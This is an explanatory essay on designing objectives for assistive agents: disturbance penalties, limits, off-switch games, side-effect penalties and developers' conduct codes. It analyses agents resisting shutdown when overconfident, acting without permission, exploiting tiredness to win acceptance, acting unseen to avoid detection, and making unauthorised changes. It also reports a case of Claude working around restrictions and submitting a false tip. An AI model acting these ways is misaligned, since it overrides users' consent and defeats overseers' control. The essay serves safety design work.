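| Design | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Price | Task reward − λ × disturbance |
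| Hard limit | Task reward, provided that disturbance stays at or below D |
| Uncertainty | The person's utility, which the agent has to infer |
| Side-effect penalty | Task reward − β × difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing |

The designer chooses the weights λ and β and the limit D.

### A price for disturbance

An agent whose objective includes a penalty for disturbance can still disturb someone for a good enough reason. Suppose the penalty, λ, is 2 for each point of disturbance. A warning that the sauce is burning is worth 20 points and causes 3 points of disturbance, so it scores 20 − 6 = 14 and the assistant gives it. A question about napkins is worth 1 point and causes 1 point of disturbance, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the assistant keeps quiet.

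A penalty for disturbing people discourages only the disturbances the designer has counted. If the designer counts only speech, a robot can stand in front of the sink all evening without losing any points. The penalty also doesn't limit the total number of disturbances. If ten remarks each score slightly above zero after the penalty, the assistant will make all ten.

The experiments on interruption and distance suggest what to count:

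disturbance = interruption at this moment + discomfort at this distance + surcharge for recent refusals

This example assumes an offer worth 7.5 points and a λ of 1. In the earlier examples, an interruption did 6 points of harm when the cook was busy and about 3.8 between steps, and a robot 50 cm in front of the cook caused 2.3 points of discomfort. Each refusal in the past hour adds 1 point, which is a guess.

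| Situation | Interruption | Distance | Refusals | Total | Make the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook busy, robot at 50 cm | 6 | 2.3 | 0 | 8.3 | No |
| Between steps, robot in the doorway | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | Yes |
| The same, after four refusals | 3.8 | 0 | 4 | 7.8 | No |

This sum treats a point of annoyance and a point of discomfort as equal, but the experiments don't show whether they are. If a point of discomfort counts for half as much, the first total falls to 7.15, and the robot should approach the busy cook after all.

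Stress and time are just as hard to compare. In the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, questions on the same topic cut people's working time by 2.5 minutes but raised their stress by 2.6 points. Leaving aside the time spent on the questions themselves, the interruptions helped people only if they would have given up less than about 58 seconds to avoid each point of stress. A designer could put the different harms on one scale by asking people what they would pay to avoid each kind. Horvitz and Apacible did this, but only for interruptions.

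*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need to allow for incomplete preferences. A person with incomplete preferences can't rank some pairs of options and doesn't regard them as equal either. For example, a cook might be unable to say how many saved minutes would make up for having a robot working close beside them, so any number the designer picked would be arbitrary.

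### A hard limit

Limits let the designer measure each kind of disturbance in its own unit. A household might allow three optional remarks an evening, keep the robot at least 50 cm away except when it hands something over, and bar it from the bedrooms. The designer doesn't have to decide how many remarks equal a step closer, and anyone can check whether the robot complied. The interruption budgets described earlier are limits of this kind.

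A limit on remarks and a penalty for each remark can lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary day. Suppose the assistant usually has ten things to say in an evening, worth 1 to 10 points. With a limit of three, it should make the remarks worth 8, 9 and 10, as it would with a penalty of 7.5 points per remark. On an evening when six remarks are worth at least 8 points, the limit blocks three of them, while the penalty allows all six. When nothing is worth more than 5, the limit still allows three minor remarks, while the penalty allows none.

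Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that limits work well if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are otherwise too rigid. A rule against irreversible changes would rightly stop a robot from knocking over a vase to save a few steps. It would also stop the robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much someone wanted one.

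Other limits restrict which actions an agent may take, rather than how many. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of changes the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked only to reply to a customer was not authorised to comment on a linked internal ticket. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs.

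The models did worst when a request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two. Their instructions were to ask a short question instead of guessing, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of these tasks. The rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. An instruction is therefore not a hard limit unless something enforces it. An email program could refuse to forward either message until the user picked one, but it would have to detect the ambiguity first.

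The paper also reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That figure is inflated, because ambiguous tasks have no goal to check and so always count as successful. Without those tasks, it is 4.1%. Restraint did not have to reduce the number of tasks completed. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

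### Uncertainty about what the person wants

A penalty and a limit both require the designer to specify in advance what people mind. In an assistance game, the agent tries to serve a person's goals without being certain what they are. It has no goals of its own, and it learns about the person's goals from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can:

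- act without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth U
- propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it or switches the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the kitchen robot is set to put away everything on the counter. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this is worth +6 to the cook and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −8.

- **Acting** is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4.
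- **Switching off** is worth 0.
- **Proposing and waiting** is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6, because a well-informed cook allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad.

Waiting for the cook's decision gains 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 points, which equals the expected harm that the veto prevents (0.4 × 8). In general, the gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (here 3.6) and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (here 3.2). The gain can't be negative as long as the person always chooses well, so the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning explains why the information gained by asking a question is valuable.

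In the original off-switch game, there is no penalty for asking the person to decide. According to Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results depend on this. In a kitchen, deciding takes some of the cook's attention, so proposing an action and waiting is worthwhile only if the penalty for doing so is less than 3.2 points.

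If the penalty for asking a question is above 3.2 points, the robot's best choice is to clear the counter without asking. At a penalty of 4 points, for example, asking is worth −0.4, acting is worth 0.4 and doing nothing is worth 0. A designer who penalizes only questions can therefore make an agent act without permission. Clearing the counter also disturbs the cook, and if the designer subtracts 1 point for that, acting is worth −0.6 and the robot should leave the counter alone.

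### Overconfident robots and fallible people

The gain from waiting shrinks if the robot is too sure of itself. Suppose it puts the chance that the cook wants a clear counter at 95% when the true chance is still 60%. The cook may also make mistakes, allowing a bad action or vetoing a good one 10% of the time. The table shows what the robot expects from each choice:

| The robot's belief | Act | Ask a cook who is never wrong | Ask a cook who is wrong 10% of the time |
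|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 95% (overconfident) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The overconfident robot expects to gain only 0.4 points from asking a cook who is never wrong, so even a small penalty for asking deters it. If the cook is wrong 10% of the time, the robot acts without asking even when there is no penalty. It expects this to gain 0.2 points, but the household loses 2.5.

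If asking has no penalty, a robot with an accurate belief should ask the cook unless the cook is wrong more than 47% of the time. An overconfident robot stops asking once the cook's error rate reaches about 7%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that if people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

Sometimes a robot is right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites later work by Milli and colleagues, who found that an agent that acts on a fallible person's underlying preferences can do better for that person than one that follows instructions literally. But a robot can't tell from its own confidence whether it is right,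 like the car, or wrong, like the overconfident kitchen robot, because both are confident that the person is mistaken. Good calibration would help, but a household would still be safer with an off switch that works regardless of what the robot believes.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it really didn't know. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, so making a robot doubt everything isn't a solution. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a home robot has thousands.

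The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption in an example about deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
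|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which earns an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point. Running legacy code without asking, and asking only about modern code, earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 points. So even a perfectly rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

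If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, though, the user could safely make every decision. A question should therefore include what the assistant has noticed. "This bowl of cloudy water has been here for an hour. May I empty it?" is a better question than "May I tidy up?", although it takes longer to hear. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or letting the user and assistant exchange a limited amount, can make the best-performing assistant defer less often.

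Researchers have begun to apply assistance games to larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses the building game Minecraft, with an assistant that can't see what its partner wants to build and must infer it from about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. In a study, the assistant reduced the number of actions human participants needed to complete building tasks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on uncertainty. It gives the agent a small set of separate utilities and proves that these make the agent accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

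### Penalising side effects

A side-effect penalty compares the world after the agent's action with the world as it would have been without it, so the designer doesn't need to list every bowl and vase that the robot should leave alone. Patel and Chernova's measure of a home robot's worth makes a similar comparison, but for a person's goals and effort.

Krakovna and colleagues call their penalty relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, they ask how easily the agent could still bring it about, and how easily it could have done so after doing nothing. The penalty is the average loss:

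penalty = average over all states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability after acting, 0)

Suppose a kitchen has 100 possible states, all of which the robot can reach. If the robot empties the bowl of cooking water, it can no longer reach the 20 states that need the water, so the penalty is 20/100 = 0.2. If it only moves the bowl, it can still reach all 100, so the penalty is 0. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot could restore the original state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

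The result depends on what counts as "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines in small grid worlds:

- **The state at the start.** The agent gets a penalty for any lasting change, whoever causes it. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. A kitchen robot with this baseline might try to stop the cook from breaking eggs.
- **The state if the agent had never acted.** An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
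- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This removes both problems, as long as the agent also looks ahead to delayed effects, such as a vase that will fall off the belt two steps later.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of the states it can reach. For each of these goals, Q is how well the agent could do from now on:

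penalty = sum of |Q after acting − Q after doing nothing| / sum of Q after doing nothing

Suppose the robot could score 4 at making sauce, 3 at washing up and 3 at laying the table if it does nothing. Emptying the bowl lowers the first score to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 3/10 = 0.3. The extra goals don't have to be sensible. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would be stuck.

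Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in ability. If it penalised only losses, an agent could prevent its own shutdown without penalty, because staying on leaves it better able to do everything. But the method also penalises a robot for turning down the heat under a burning sauce, because this keeps open options that would otherwise have disappeared. Relative reachability does not penalise the robot for this.

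Both methods protect bowls, vases and files better than they protect attention, because an interruption rarely leaves a lasting change. If the robot asks about napkins while the cook is pouring hot caramel, the penalty is close to zero, even if it asks twenty times, because every pan is still in place afterwards. A robot that blocks the way to the sink can step aside, so it hardly changes which states can still be reached. A designer could include the cook's concentration in the description of the world, but the robot can't observe it well, and the cook will probably regain it within minutes. A home robot would therefore need a side-effect penalty for the kitchen and a separate penalty or limit for demands on the cook's attention.

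### A price that makes silence the best choice

If the penalty for disturbance is too high, an agent scores best by never helping. Suppose nothing an assistant could say is worth more than 9 points, and every remark causes at least 1 point of disturbance. If the penalty per point of disturbance, λ, is above 9, every remark loses points, so the assistant scores best by staying silent.

In an experiment by Turner and colleagues, an agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal. Reaching it also ended the episode, and because the agent could then do nothing else, it received the maximum penalty, λ. Reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1, the agent never reached it.

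One suggestion is to start with a high weight on restraint and lower it until the agent becomes useful, which reduces the risk of releasing an agent that isn't cautious enough. This is quick and harmless in simulation, but in a home it could mean weeks with a useless assistant. The household might also stop lowering the weight too soon, without realising what help it was missing.

The other remedy is to penalise an agent for failing to help when it should. Like Patel and Chernova's measure, relative reachability doesn't penalise a robot for standing by while a sauce burns, so the task reward has to include a penalty for the burned sauce. Tests should also include moments that call for help, or an agent that always stays silent will get a perfect score. Extra training doesn't guarantee the right balance between helping and holding back, as results from the video models trained for proactive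 use show.

### Rewarding acceptance

An objective can reward offers that people accept and penalise those they refuse, instead of penalising disturbance itself. The agent can then raise its acceptance rate without becoming more helpful, by wording its offers more persuasively or making them when people are too tired to refuse.

Suppose an assistant offers to plan the week's menus, which would help the cook 30% of the time. The cook considers each offer at six o'clock and accepts 30% of them, but is tired by eleven and accepts 70%. If the assistant gains 1 point for each acceptance and loses 0.5 for each refusal, an offer averages 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 points at six and 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 at eleven. The assistant will learn to wait until eleven, although its help is no better then. Better sensors would make this worse, because an agent that can recognise when someone is free can also learn to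 recognise when someone is worn out.

This is a prediction from how the reward works, and none of the studies of assistants covered so far tested for it. As related evidence, Garber and colleagues cite work by Lang and colleagues on training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. When people can't see everything the system did, this training can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. Choosing code suggestions by predicted acceptance likewise favoured trivial ones, as described earlier.

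One remedy is to reward the assistant for later outcomes instead of for the person's acceptance. The assistant could check whether the cook used the menus or threw them out, or ask the next morning. But asking is another interruption and, as An points out about open-ended assistance, nobody has validated an outcome to measure. A designer could also train the component that times interruptions on how disruptive they would be, rather than on whether the person said yes.

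If the assistant makes some offers at random times, a designer can compare early and late ones to detect whether it is taking advantage of tiredness. If people accept late offers more often but also regret them more often, that is a sign that it is. Randomised prompts already work well enough in health research for this to be practical, but it would need a few weeks of data from each household or data pooled from many households.

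### Acting unseen

If an agent loses points only when someone notices a disturbance, it gains by acting when nobody is looking. Suppose the robot gets 2 points for emptying the bowl and loses 3 if the cook notices. Emptying it in front of the cook is worth 2 − 3 = −1. If the cook has a 20% chance of noticing while answering the door, emptying it then is worth 2 − (0.2 × 3) = 1.4 on average, so the robot waits until the cook goes to the door.

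Waiting until the kitchen is empty takes away the cook's only chance to object to what the robot does with the bowl, even though it looks like good manners to an observer. The same wait would be considerate if the robot were about to run a noisy vacuum cleaner.

Theory supports the worry. According to Garber and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues found that agents in assistance games can have an incentive to tamper with what people observe. Even ideal agents can have this incentive, so better training methods alone wouldn't remove it.

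In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the changes affected only the user's own workspace, where no outsider would see them. A designer who relied on complaints from recipients would miss these runs. This isn't evidence that the models were hiding the changes, because nothing in the test rewarded the models for going unnoticed.

An agent's objective should penalize the effects of its actions rather than people's reactions to them. Side-effect penalties already do this. For example, a robot that throws out the cooking water is penalized even if the cook doesn't notice. A software benchmark does something similar by replaying every change from a log instead of relying on the agent's own account. This works where every action is recorded, but a home robot's log may not show that it brushed against a pan.

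An agent can also report what it has done without interrupting anyone. A robot might silently add a line to the phone's screen for each thing it has moved. Designers would have to require this, because most of the older agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often failed to mention an assumption they had acted on.

### Developers' written rules

Developers have begun to write down when their models should pause, ask or stop, as in the approval rules for Muse and dots. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

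Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. No amount of task reward can make up for breaking these requirements. Utilities with this property are called non-Archimedean, and they avoid the need to decide how much task reward human control is worth. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would follow it.

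A report from another developer, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), shows why such a rule might be needed. It describes cases where Claude models did things they shouldn't have during tests and internal work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

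Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence": Claude can't complete a task as given, so it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

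Anthropic says that the cases it has found of Claude working around a restriction had minimal impact. These examples don't establish how often Claude does this or why, but an objective that rewards only finished tasks would encourage it. Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points, stopping earns nothing, and the developer detects one workaround in ten. The penalty for a detected workaround would have to be more than 100 points before stopping became the better choice.

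The developer could instead give credit for stopping and explaining why. With a penalty of 20 points, a workaround is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average, so stopping would have to earn more than 8. But an agent that gets 9 points for stopping and 10 for finishing will give up on any task it has less than a 90% chance of completing. The developer would therefore have to give the credit only when the task couldn't be done within the rules, and would need tests that include both kinds of task.

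In response, Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely and has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension works even if the new training fails, but Anthropic can't use those evaluations to test whether Claude now stops when it meets a restriction on a real website.
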